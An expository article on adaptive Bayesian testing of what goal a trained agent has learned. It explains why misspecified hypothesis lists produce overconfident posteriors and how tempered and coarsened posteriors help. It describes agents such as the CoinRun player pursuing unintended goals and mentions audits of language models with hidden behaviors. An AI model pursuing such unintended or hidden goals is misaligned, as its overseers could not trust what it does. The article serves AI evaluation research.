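# Tempered and generalized posteriors as a guard against overconfidence in adaptive goal testing

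## Testing an agent's goals with a list that may lack the true one

In adaptive goal testing, an evaluator tries to find out what goal an agent picked up when it was rewarded for some behavior in training. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, a robot or a language model. The evaluator lists candidate goals, assigns each a probability, and chooses situations in which to watch the agent. After every test, the evaluator revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence.

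Bayes' rule assumes that some item on the list describes the agent correctly. When none does, the rule can still leave the evaluator nearly certain of a wrong goal. Statisticians have the same problem with their own models and have proposed several more cautious updates. The posterior is the distribution of belief after the evidence. A tempered posterior moves less than Bayes' rule would on the same evidence, and a generalized posterior may replace the rule's measure of how well each goal fits the evidence.

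### One behavior, several goals

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by reaching a coin. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still played competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication with the same outcome.

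The training levels could not have revealed this, because an agent that seeks the coin, one that heads for the wall and one that simply runs right all do the same thing there and collect the same reward. Moving the coin distinguishes the coin-seeking agent from the other two. To distinguish between those two, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent went through all 114 times it reached the wall, which favors "run right" over "go to the wall".

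The ambiguity is general. Amin and Singh (2016) show in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an observer cannot determine an agent's reward function by watching it in a single fixed environment, however long they watch. If the observer can set up any environment with the same states and actions, they can recover the reward as fully as theory allows in a small (logarithmic) number of experiments. Real evaluators fall between these two cases because they have a limited set of tests, but the difference between the cases is the reason to choose tests at all.

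It is also hard to guess which of the goals that fit training an agent will turn out to have. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem (89% of 102 trials), so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach one colored shape, or two in succession, and then ran each agent 100 times on each of 276 pairs of objects. For these agents, shape tended to matter more than color, and values from the first stage of training survived the second. An evaluator who listed only the most recent training goal would have missed some of the agents' goals. Their choices were still fairly orderly, since a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out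 pairs.

### Weighing one hypothesis against another

A goal hypothesis expresses a candidate goal as a probability for each thing the agent might do in each test. A test (a "design" in statistics) is a situation the evaluator chooses to put the agent in, and its outcome is what the agent then does. Turning a goal such as "seeks the coin" into probabilities also requires a model of how reliably the agent acts on its goal, since even an agent that seeks the coin sometimes falls into the lava. A common choice for this noise model is the Boltzmann rule, which makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × the action's value for the goal). At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it gets closer to always choosing the best action for the goal.

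The prior is the probability the evaluator gives a hypothesis before the test, and the likelihood is the probability the hypothesis gave to the outcome that actually occurred. Bayes' rule makes the posterior proportional to prior times likelihood. For two hypotheses A and B it is handiest in logarithms:

log-odds of A over B after the test = log-odds before + log[ P(outcome | A) / P(outcome | B) ]

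Log-odds computed with natural logarithms are measured in nats. Log-odds of 0 mean even odds, and 3 means about 20 to 1. On a CoinRun training level, "seek the coin" and "run right" give the outcome the same probability, so the second term is log 1 = 0, and even a thousand such levels would leave the evaluator's log-odds unchanged.

Levels with a moved coin provide some evidence about the agent's goal, but less than one might expect, because coins often lie in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, found that an agent with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Suppose "run right" gives a pick-up probability of 0.555 and "seek the coin" gives 0.95 (the second number is invented). A pick-up then adds log(0.95/0.555) = 0.54 nats in favor of "seek the coin", and a miss subtracts 2.19 nats.

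The rule uses only the ratio of the likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes evidence as supporting a hypothesis by undermining its competitors, which is how the formula works. If A gave the outcome a probability of 0.02 and B gave it 0.001, the log-odds move about 3 nats toward A, even though the outcome was improbable under A too.

### Choosing the next test

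To pick a good test, the evaluator needs a measure of how far an outcome would shift the probabilities, usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same items, this is the sum of P × log(P/Q) over those items. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise, and generally changes if they swap places. Here P is the posterior and Q is the prior.

The outcome is unknown before the test, so the evaluator averages the divergence over the possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability under the current mixture of hypotheses. This average is the expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley introduced in 1956 for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than reach a decision.

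A small case can be done by hand. Two hypotheses are equally likely, and they give some action probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, so the overall chance of the action is 0.5. If the agent takes it, the posterior is 0.75 and 0.25, and the divergence from the prior is

0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5) = 0.304 − 0.173 = 0.131.

If the agent does something else, the two posteriors swap values and the divergence is the same, so the expected gain is about 0.13 nats. A test certain to decide between the two goals would yield log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

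If both hypotheses had given the action a probability of 0.5, the outcome would have been just as hard to predict, but the information gain would have been zero. Confusing unpredictability with information gain can ruin a testing procedure. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, inferred a demonstrator's rewards from its paths through a small grid, choosing each starting square by expected information gain. They compared this with an earlier rule that picks the start where the demonstrator's actions are hardest to predict. One square was a "jail" with no way out, where no action is better than any other and the demonstrator acts at random. The earlier rule chose the jail every time, so its demonstrations gave no information about the rewards. Expected information gain did better than both the earlier rule and random choice,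 but the demonstrations were synthetic and came from the noise model that the method assumes, so the comparison shows how the method performs when its likelihood is right.

The adaptive procedure repeatedly computes the expected gain of every available test, runs the test with the largest gain, and updates by Bayes' rule, using each posterior as the next prior. For example, suppose there are three hypotheses about the CoinRun agent, with prior probability 0.5 on "seek the coin" (the designers' intention) and 0.25 each on "go to the wall" and "run right". Two tests are available, with illustrative probabilities.

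| Test and recorded outcome | Seek the coin | Go to the wall | Run right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin on a ledge off the route: agent fetches it | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Same level, passable end wall: agent goes through | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The ledge test has an expected gain of 0.49 nats and the wall test 0.39, so the evaluator runs the ledge test. The agent ignores the coin, and the probabilities become 0.05, 0.475 and 0.475. Repeating the ledge test would now have an expected gain of only 0.12 nats, while the expected gain of the wall test has risen to 0.49, so the evaluator switches to the wall test. The agent goes through the wall, and the probability of "run right" rises to about 0.945.

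Audits of language models already follow roughly this procedure, but without the calculations. *AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models with hidden behaviors for such audits, along with an investigator agent. The agent, itself a language model, interacts with a target model over several turns and then predicts its hidden behavior.

### When no hypothesis on the list is right

The evaluator uses the likelihood first to calculate the expected gain and so choose which test to run, and then to interpret the result. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, make the same point about experimenters in general, who rely on their model both to design experiments and to draw inferences from the results. An error in the likelihood can therefore lead the evaluator away from the tests that would expose the error.

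Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, describe someone who fits a straight line and chooses measurements by expected information gain about its coefficients. This person will always measure at the extremes of the range, whatever the prior. That is sensible if the relationship is a line, but if it is a curve, they will never measure the middle of the range, where the bend would show. David MacKay conceded in *Information-based objective functions for active data selection* (1992) that criteria of this kind all assume a correct hypothesis space, which "may prove to be their main weakness".

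A list of goal hypotheses is misspecified when no hypothesis on it gives the right probabilities for what the agent does. Each hypothesis combines a goal with a noise model, so this can happen because the agent's true goal is missing from the list or because the noise model is wrong.

In one case, the right goal is on the list but the noise model is wrong. Figures from the CoinRun follow-up show how much this can matter. Suppose the evaluator assumes that an agent running right touches the coin by accident in only 5% of levels, while a coin-seeker gets it in 95%. Each pick-up then adds 2.94 nats in favor of the coin, and each miss subtracts as much. If an agent gets the coin in 59.13% of levels, the log-odds move toward "seek the coin" by an average of 0.54 nats per level. If the evaluator replaces the 5% with the baseline's 55.5% and keeps the same goals and data, the log-odds instead move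 toward "run right" by an average of 0.58 nats per level.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied this kind of error mathematically. In their setup, an agent turns its reward into behavior by one rule, but the observer assumes another and infers a reward that would produce the observed behavior under the assumed rule. They ask how far the inferred reward can be from the true one, using a distance that is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all possible policies alike. They conclude that very mild errors in the assumed rule can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

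In the other kind of misspecification, the right goal is missing from the list. If "run right" is removed from the table above and the evaluator starts with even odds on the coin and the wall, "go to the wall" has a probability of 0.95 after the ledge test. Then the agent walks through the wall. Both remaining hypotheses gave that a probability of 0.05, so the ratio is 1, and the evaluator remains 95% sure that the agent wants to reach the wall, even though the agent has gone past it. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) addressed this problem in robots that infer what a person wants. They point out that such methods search for the correct hypothesis without checking whether there is one. They had the robot estimate β together with the objective, so that a low β under every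 hypothesis would serve as a warning.

The two kinds of error are hard to tell apart from behavior alone. Bobu and colleagues concede that a person may want something the robot cannot represent and still behave in a way that one of its hypotheses explains tolerably well, so the robot treats the mismatch as slight noise. More varied observations can eventually reveal that a goal is missing, but a procedure that chooses its tests with the faulty likelihood may be slow to collect them.

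If only the noise model is wrong, the true goal is still on the list, and a more cautious update might keep the evaluator from ruling it out before a better test is available. If the true goal is missing from the list, caution can at most reduce the evaluator's confidence in a false one. The case for tempered and generalized posteriors depends on whether trusting the likelihood less actually brings either benefit, and on what is lost by doing so when the likelihood was correct.

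## How Bayesian updating becomes certain of a wrong hypothesis

A posterior converges when nearly all of its probability is on one hypothesis. The convergence is overconfident when the evidence does not justify that much certainty, which can happen in two ways. An evaluator may correctly find the best hypothesis on the list but mistake it for a true one. Or the evaluator may become certain so early that another batch of tests on the same agent could easily have made them just as certain of something else.

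### Certainty about the best hypothesis on the list

The log-loss of a hypothesis on a test is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome. A probability of 0.95 gives a log-loss of 0.05 nats, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3 nats. Each test moves the log-odds between two hypotheses by the difference between their log-losses. If hypothesis A's log-loss is lower than B's by 0.01 nats on average, A will be about 10 nats ahead after 1,000 tests, which is odds of 22,000 to 1. Even a slight average advantage leads to near certainty if the evaluator keeps testing.

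The statistician Robert Berk proved in 1966 that, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest expected log-loss, whether or not that hypothesis is true. If several hypotheses tie, he showed only that the posterior concentrates on them as a group. A short list of hypotheses normally meets the theorem's technical conditions, but Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen found a regression problem with many candidate models in which ordinary updating failed to concentrate on the model with the smallest expected log-loss.

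Expected log-loss is the sum of the agent's own unpredictability, which is the same for every hypothesis, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the agent's real behavior to the hypothesis. The best-fitting hypothesis, which statisticians call pseudo-true, is therefore the one with the smallest divergence. Under Bayes' rule, the average change in the log-odds between two hypotheses depends only on the difference between their divergences, so two hypotheses that are off by 0.01 and 0.02 nats per test produce the same average change as two that are off by 3.01 and 3.02.

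So a posterior of 0.99 means that if one of the listed hypotheses is right, it is almost certainly this one. An evaluator who reports only that the agent almost certainly has this goal leaves out that condition. Adding "some other goal" to the list does not help much, because the evaluator can update that entry only after assigning a probability to every outcome under it, which makes it another specific hypothesis that may be wrong.

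This can happen quickly. In the CoinRun example with the mistaken 5% rate of accidental pick-ups, an average shift of 0.54 nats per level leads the evaluator to favor the coin by more than 40,000 to 1 after 20 levels.

### An agent that acts half the time

Bayesian updating can also become certain of one hypothesis when two are equally good. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) try to explain why Bayesian methods assign suspiciously high probabilities to evolutionary trees. These probabilities are so often 100% that biologists commonly print only the exceptions. Their simplest case is the fair-coin paradox. Suppose an agent presses a button at random in half of all tests. Hypothesis H1 gives a press a probability of 0.4, and H2 gives it 0.6. The two hypotheses are equally wrong, and the evaluator starts with even odds between them.

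Each press moves the log-odds toward H2 by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 nats, and each test without a press moves them back by the same amount:

log-odds of H2 over H1 = 0.405 × (presses − non-presses).

The difference between the numbers of presses and non-presses averages zero, but it behaves like a random walk, so its typical size is the square root of the number of tests. The posterior stays between 0.01 and 0.99 only if the log-odds are within 4.6 nats of zero, which means the two counts can differ by no more than 11. A difference that small is likely after a hundred tests but very unlikely after a million.

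| Number of tests | Standard deviation of the log-odds (nats) | Share of data sets with a posterior between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 40.5 | 8.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 405 | 0.9% |

In the limit, the evaluator becomes certain of H1 half the time and of H2 the other half, even though the data favor neither.

Suppose the agent presses the button 520 times in 1,000. An agent that presses at random could easily produce this count, yet the odds for H2 over H1 are about 11 million to 1. H2 fits the data badly, since it predicts about 600 presses and 520 is more than five standard deviations below that. If the list had included a hypothesis with a press probability of 0.5, the same data would have favored it over H2 by about 220,000 to 1.

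Bayesian updating can become certain of the worse hypothesis even when the two are not exactly tied. Yang and Zhu write that the method may become "overconfident before it becomes reliable". They changed H1 from 0.4 to 0.42, which makes it the better hypothesis. H1 must win eventually, by Berk's result, but its advantage is only 0.0074 nats per test. After 1,000 tests that adds up to 7.4 nats, while the random part of the log-odds has a standard deviation of 11.5. The posterior probability of H2, the worse hypothesis, exceeds 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets of that size, and in more than 1% of data sets at every size from 36 tests to 11,611.

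The problem depends on the two hypotheses lying on opposite sides of the truth. If the evaluator compares 0.42 with 0.4 instead of 0.6, 0.42 has exactly the same average advantage, because 0.4 and 0.6 are equally wrong. But the random part is about nine times smaller, so 0.42 wins almost every time.

An overly precise noise model has a similar effect. In another of Yang and Zhu's examples, an unbiased scale gives readings with a standard deviation of 1, and the two hypotheses are that it reads too low or too high by some unknown amount. If the analyst assumes the correct noise, the posterior for "too low" is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1, so one hypothesis or the other passes 0.99 in 2% of large data sets. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of a third, Yang and Zhu's formula gives about 44%. An evaluator who overestimates how reliably an agent pursues its goal makes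 the same mistake.

### Overconfidence in published models

Nobody knows the true model in real applications, so it is harder to show that a posterior is overconfident. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) used the bootstrap, which resamples the data to imitate other data sets researchers might have collected. If a posterior of 0.99 reflects strong evidence, most resampled data sets should favor the same model.

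Oelrich and colleagues first examine the Smets-Wouters model, a well-known model of the economy that its creators had compared with eight restricted variants. One variant received a posterior probability of 0.99. When Oelrich and colleagues computed the posterior on 1,000 resampled data sets, some model exceeded 0.99 in 35% of them, and five different models did so at least once. The model's creators seem not to have believed the original 0.99 figure, since they kept using the base version, which had a probability of 0.01.

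The second case concerns which of three brain regions receives the input when people listen to speech. The published posterior was 1.00 for one region, but resampling the 25 subjects sometimes produced conclusive evidence for another.

For linear regression, Oelrich and colleagues derived how much the log-odds between two wrong models vary from one data set to the next. They vary more when the models approximate the truth in very different ways, when each is flexible in ways the other is not, and when both underestimate the variability of the data. At least the first condition holds for a typical list of goal hypotheses, because the evaluator wants clearly distinct goals and so includes only a few, widely separated ones. Oelrich and colleagues warn that covering the range of possibilities with only a few such models makes overconfidence very likely.

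### The mix of tests decides the winner

So far the evaluator has had no choice of tests. Expected information gain favors tests on which the hypotheses make very different predictions, and these tests also move the log-odds the most per run. Suppose there is a second test in which the agent again acts half the time, but H1 and H2 assign the action probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51. At even odds, the expected gain is 0.0002 nats for this test and 0.02 for the test with 0.4 and 0.6, so the evaluator would choose the 0.4/0.6 test every time. After 1,000 runs of that test, the probability of one hypothesis or the other is above 0.99 in 73% of cases, compared with about 3 in 10,000 for the second test. The evaluator's preference would be sensible if one hypothesis were true, but both are false, so it only makes the evaluator certain of a wrong hypothesis sooner.

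Choosing tests can also change which hypothesis is the best-fitting one. Suppose two tests, A and B, are available. H1 gives the action a probability of 0.9 on both, and H2 gives it 0.5 on both. The agent in fact acts with probability 0.8 on A and 0.6 on B. An action moves the log-odds toward H1 by log(0.9/0.5) = 0.588 nats, and any other outcome moves them toward H2 by log(0.5/0.1) = 1.609. The average movement toward H1 is then

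on A: 0.8 × 0.588 − 0.2 × 1.609 = +0.148 nats

on B: 0.6 × 0.588 − 0.4 × 1.609 = −0.291 nats.

The two balance when about 66% of the tests are type A. The posterior converges on H1 if the share is higher and on H2 if it is lower.

| Share of A tests | Average log-odds of H1 over H2 after 1,000 tests (nats) |
|---|---|
| 100% | +148 |
| 80% | +60 |
| 50% | −71 |
| 0% | −291 |

The standard deviation around these averages is roughly 30 nats, so the sign rarely differs from that of the average. Two evaluators with the same list, prior and agent could become practically certain, one of H1 and the other of H2, because one ran mostly A tests and the other split the tests evenly.

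Each hypothesis makes the same prediction on both tests, so the tests have equal expected information gain at any odds (0.10 nats at even odds), and the tie-breaking rule decides which one is run. A program that picks the first test on its list will run A forever and settle on H1, while one that alternates will settle on H2. The misspecification is visible in the data, because the agent acts 80% of the time on one test and 60% on the other, while each hypothesis predicts the same rate on both. Updating does not reveal this discrepancy, so the evaluator has to look for it separately.

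An evaluator may also never run the test that would expose the error. *Learning to Outgrow a Theory* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives a case with two experiments. In the assumed model, the first experiment measures an unknown quantity θ with some noise, and the second has an average result of zero whatever θ is. The model is right about the first experiment, but the second's true average is not zero. Under the assumed model, the second experiment's expected information gain about θ is zero, so a procedure that picks each experiment by the information expected from that experiment alone runs the first every time and never detects the error. Ma and colleagues add that the candidate theories may come to agree because they all lack the same mechanism, so their agreement does not show that any of them is correct.

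### Adaptive tests against random tests

How much this matters depends on how far the chosen tests differ from the situations the evaluator cares about. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) compared tests chosen by expected information gain with tests drawn at random from those situations. The study simulated 1,000 experiments of 100 tests each and measured how well the resulting model predicted new observations from the full range of situations.

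In the first setting, a quadratic curve generated the data, and the learner fitted a straight line, a quadratic or a cubic. With the quadratic or the cubic, whose model classes contain the true curve, adaptive tests reduced the prediction error faster than random tests, and both ended at the lowest possible error. With the straight line, adaptive tests led to worse predictions than random tests, and the gap was wider the worse the line fitted. In this kind of regression, the results do not affect which tests the learner chooses, so it picks the same points it would pick if the line were correct.

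The second setting is closer to goal testing. Simulated people accepted or rejected gambles from a set of 200, and the learner tried to infer their preferences. The learner assumed expected utility theory, in which a gamble's value is the average utility of its outcomes. The people actually followed cumulative prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities and give extra weight to losses. A rule of the same form as the Boltzmann rule turned values into choices. Adaptive testing again did better than random testing when the learner's theory was right, but its predictions were systematically worse when the theory was wrong.

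Sloman and colleagues also found that assuming more noise reduced the damage. In the regression setting, raising the assumed standard deviation from 100 to 1,000 removed the disadvantage of adaptive tests. A noisier model could have helped either by leading to better tests or by making the learner less sure of what the results meant. To separate the two, they applied the noisier model to tests that the original model had chosen. The improvement was nearly the same, so almost all of the benefit came from how the learner interpreted the results. However, they note that a learner who assumes more noise can conclude less from a limited number of tests.

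Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyze where the extra error comes from. They split the squared prediction error, averaged over the situations that matter, into three terms:

(best − truth)² + (learned − best)² + 2 × (best − truth) × (learned − best)

Here "best" is the prediction of the best model in the class, and "learned" is the prediction of the model the learner ended up with. The first term measures misspecification, and no choice of tests can reduce it. The second is estimation error. The third, which they call error amplification or de-amplification, is positive when the two errors point the same way and negative when they partly cancel.

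Suppose the agent takes an action with probability 0.7, the best-fitting hypothesis assigns it 0.8, and the evaluator currently predicts 0.9. The terms are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02, so the third doubles the error from 0.02 to 0.04. If the evaluator predicted 0.7, the third term would be −0.02 and the two mistakes would cancel exactly.

The second term alone can be large. In one of their experiments, the learner fits a straight line to the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x² for x between −4 and 4. The best line over the whole range has a mean squared error of 5.7. When the learner chooses measurements to maximize information gain, it takes many at the two ends, and the fitted line has an error of 34.1. The extra 28.4 is all estimation error, and more data at the ends would not reduce it.

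Tang and colleagues propose two new rules for selecting tests. One multiplies expected information gain by a factor that favors tests resembling the situations of interest, and the other also includes a factor for de-amplification. They tried both with wrong models in three simulated problems: fitting the line above (10 tests), locating two sources of a signal (30 tests) and estimating how a body absorbs a drug (10 tests). The rule with both factors had the lowest error in all three. In the signal problem, the error under plain information gain rose slowly as tests accumulated, even though the set of tests was becoming more representative. The rule with both factors had the lowest error there despite choosing the least representative tests, so unrepresentative testing cannot fully explain the error.

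The case for de-amplification is weaker than it appears from these results. In the straight-line problem the third term is always zero, so the gain must have come from the second term. The learner also does not know the truth, so it has to guess which tests would de-amplify. The rule guesses by looking for a large gap between the learned model and a stand-in for the best one, but the gap can be large whether the errors cancel or add up. Both rules also assume that the evaluator knows which situations matter, and an evaluator of a trained agent may not.

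### When an informative test does harm

The statistician David Blackwell proved that a more informative experiment is, on average, at least as good for every decision. In his sense, one experiment is more informative than another if adding noise to its results could reproduce the results of the other. *On the Misinformation in a Statistical Experiment* (Callahan and Catanach, 2026) shows that this guarantee fails when the model is wrong, and that the designs ranked as most informative can produce confident but incorrect conclusions.

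Suppose an agent presses a button half the time, but the evaluator considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of a press is 0.4 or that it is 0.6. Before any tests, the evaluator gives the two hypotheses even odds, so it predicts a press with probability 0.5, which is exactly right. After a million tests, it is almost always certain of one hypothesis and predicts 0.4 or 0.6. The evaluator would have made better predictions if it had discarded the data, which is the most extreme way of adding noise.

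*Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) explains why more information can hurt someone who reasons from a wrong model. Blackwell's theorem assumes that whoever acts on the data takes the best action for the correct posterior. Iqbal and Rainforth instead consider someone who follows a fixed rule, and plot the rule's expected loss against the beliefs of a correct observer. More information is guaranteed not to hurt exactly when this curve is concave, meaning that it never falls below a straight line between two of its points. This is because information spreads the observer's beliefs toward the extremes, which cannot raise the average loss on a concave curve. The curve is always concave for someone who acts optimally on correct beliefs, but it need not be for someone who reasons from a wrong model, which Iqbal and Rainforth treat as a special case.

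Callahan and Catanach measure the harm with expected generalized information gain, a quantity from Catanach and Das (2023), *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*. The evaluator's posterior still comes from the assumed likelihood, but the average is taken over the true distribution of outcomes, and a shift in probability counts as a gain only if it is toward the right answer. If the result is negative, the test is expected to leave the evaluator worse informed.

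The CoinRun evaluator described earlier puts accidental pick-ups at 5% when the real rate is 55.5%. We assume its 95% pick-up rate for coin-seekers is correct. At even odds, the evaluator calculates an expected gain of 0.49 nats from one level. If the agent is a coin-seeker, that is also the real average gain. If the agent runs right, a pick-up cuts the probability of the correct hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.05. This happens more than half the time, so the average loss is 0.99 nats. With both kinds of agent equally likely, the expected generalized gain is −0.25 nats. The evaluator would still choose this test over one with correct likelihoods of 0.75 and 0.25, for which the expected and real average gains are both 0.13 nats.

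Expected generalized information gain does not obey Blackwell's principle either. Callahan and Catanach therefore replace the principle with other axioms, which they prove the measure satisfies. The measure is hard to use in practice because computing it requires knowing the agent's true behavior, which the evaluator is trying to find out. Catanach and Das suggest computing it for a range of plausible alternatives, or checking how sharply it changes when the assumed model is slightly off.

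## Power posteriors: raising the likelihood to a fractional power

The simplest way to trust the likelihood less is to raise it to a power between 0 and 1 before combining it with the prior. This gives the power posterior:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

The exponent η is the learning rate. At η = 1 the formula is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the posterior always equals the prior, so the evaluator learns nothing. In terms of log-odds, η multiplies the evidence:

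log-odds of A over B after the test = log-odds before + η × log[ P(outcome | A) / P(outcome | B) ]

Suppose the CoinRun agent fetches the coin from the ledge. Under Bayes' rule, this multiplies the odds of "seek the coin" over "run right" by 0.95/0.05 = 19. Raising the likelihood to the power η = 0.5 reduces that factor to √19, or about 4.4, so an evaluator who starts at even odds ends up 81% sure of "seek the coin" instead of 95%. Updating after every test still gives the same answer as updating once on all the results.

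Statisticians also call the power posterior a tempered, fractional or α-posterior. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, trace its origin to work on correct models. Walker and Hjort showed in 2001 that any η below 1 lets the posterior converge on the truth under weaker conditions on the prior than Bayes' rule needs. Grünwald connected the exponent to wrong models about ten years later.

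The argument for tempering in goal testing has three premises, each of which fails in some cases: that a wrong list of hypotheses makes the evidence look stronger than it is, that a factor below 1 corrects this, and that using the same factor for every hypothesis preserves their ranking by the data. If all three were true, the only drawback of tempering would be extra tests.

### Fewer tests, or data that are only close to the model

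The exponent can be understood as shrinking the sample. With η = 0.5, two tests with the same outcome count as one. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (Avella Medina, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2021) shows that in large samples, the power posterior from n tests is as wide as the ordinary posterior from ηn tests.

Tempering is still better than discarding tests. For the agent that presses a button half the time, the hypotheses that it presses with probability 0.4 and 0.6 are equally wrong. If an evaluator runs 10,000 tests and discards 90% of them, the log-odds between these hypotheses have a standard deviation of 12.8 nats. If the evaluator keeps all the tests and sets η = 0.1, the standard deviation is 4.1 nats, because an average over 10,000 tests varies less than an average over 1,000.

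Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, give the exponent a different justification. Standard Bayesian updating conditions on a hypothesis having produced exactly the observed data. If the right hypothesis instead produced some ideal data, and the evaluator sees a slightly corrupted version, then the evaluator knows only that the ideal data are close to the observed data and should condition on that weaker fact. Miller and Dunson call the result a coarsened posterior.

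Their derivation measures closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence D from the observed frequencies to the ideal ones. Nobody knows how large a divergence to allow, so they give the allowed amount an exponential distribution with mean 1/m. The probability that this amount exceeds D is exp(−m × D). With many tests, the ideal frequencies are close to the hypothesis's own probabilities, so D is roughly the hypothesis's average log-loss minus a term that is the same for all hypotheses. Multiplying the prior by exp(−m × D) therefore amounts to multiplying it by the likelihood raised to the power m/n. A correction for small samples changes the exponent to

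η = m / (m + n).

The effective number of tests, ηn, grows with n but never exceeds m.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a laboratory testing whether a success rate is exactly 0.5. If errors in the experiment might shift the rate by about 0.02, their rule gives m = 1/(2 × 0.02²) = 1,250. Suppose 51% of 100,000 trials succeed. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives a probability of about 1 in 2 million that the underlying rate is 0.5, while the coarsened posterior gives 0.96. If 56% succeed, the coarsened posterior probability falls to 0.004, so a large departure from 0.5 still counts as strong evidence against it.

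The laboratory had some idea how large its errors were. An evaluator who does not may choose m badly. *Coarsened Bayesian VARs* (2023), which applies the method to models of economic time series, warns that if the model is roughly correct and m is small, the credible sets are too wide and the analyst is likely to underestimate how complex the model should be.

### Wrong models can also understate the evidence

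*The Well-Tempered Likelihood* (Nachman and Thaler, 2026) gives an example in which a wrong model can make intervals too narrow or too wide. An analyst estimates an average from measurements, assuming they have a standard deviation of 1. If the real standard deviation is 2, an interval that should contain the true average 68% of the time contains it only 38% of the time. If the real standard deviation is 0.5, the interval contains the true average 95% of the time. Raising the likelihood to the power η = 1/4 corrects the interval in the first case, but the second case would need η = 4.

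Yang and Zhu found the same thing with their unbiased scale. When the analyst assumes three times the real standard deviation, the model is wrong but doesn't produce false certainty. The posterior for "too low" is between 0.37 and 0.63 in about two thirds of large data sets and almost never passes 0.99.

In goal testing, this happens when the agent is more reliable than the evaluator thinks. Suppose coin-seekers fetch the coin from the ledge 95% of the time and other agents 5% of the time, but the evaluator assumes 70% and 30%. A fetched coin then adds 0.85 nats when it should add 2.94. The evaluator would need an η of about 3.5 to correct this, and an η below 1 makes the error worse.

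A theorem by Avella Medina and colleagues supports tempering. They assume an analyst gives a small probability to the model being wrong, and they find the η that minimizes the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the reported posterior and the correct one. For a model with one parameter, the best η in large samples is 1/(1 + c), where c increases with the probability that the model is wrong and with the squared gap between the true parameter value and the best-fitting one. If c = 9, the best η is 0.1, which reduces the expected divergence from 4.5 nats to about 1.2.

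The theorem assumes such a gap. Nachman and Thaler's example has none, because the estimate is centered on the right value and only the width of the interval is wrong. The theorem therefore supports tempering when the evaluator expects to be misled about the answer itself, but not when the evaluator has only overestimated the noise.

The lists that evaluators use probably tend to make the posterior overconfident, because they contain a few widely separated goals. But if the likelihood is right, tempering slows learning. With the correct probabilities of 95% and 5%, the ledge test moves the log-odds toward the truth by 2.65 nats on average without tempering, so an evaluator who starts at even odds needs about 2 tests to become 99% sure. With η = 0.1, the evaluator needs about 17.

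### False certainty comes later

For the agent that presses the button half the time, the log-odds between the hypotheses 0.4 and 0.6 have a standard deviation of 0.405 × √n nats under Bayes' rule. Tempering multiplies this by η:

standard deviation = 0.405 × η × √n = 0.405 × √(η²n)

The posterior's tendency to land near 0 or 1 therefore depends only on η²n. With η = 0.1 and n = 100,000, η²n is 1,000, so the tempered posterior is as polarized as an ordinary one after 1,000 tests. The standard deviation is 12.8 nats in both cases.

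| Number of tests | Share of posteriors between 0.01 and 0.99, η = 1 | Share of posteriors between 0.01 and 0.99, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 27% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 8.8% | 74% |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9% | 9.0% |

(The 27% and 28% differ only because the number of presses has to be a whole number. Yang and Zhu's normal approximation gives 28.0% for both.)

A fixed η multiplies the number of tests before polarization by 1/η², but the posterior still ends up near 0 or 1. To prevent this, η would have to shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. According to *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (Ray, Avella Medina and Rush, 2026), 1/√n is also a threshold in regular models with continuous parameters, where the prior pulls the posterior mean noticeably away from the best-fitting estimate if η shrinks that fast or faster.

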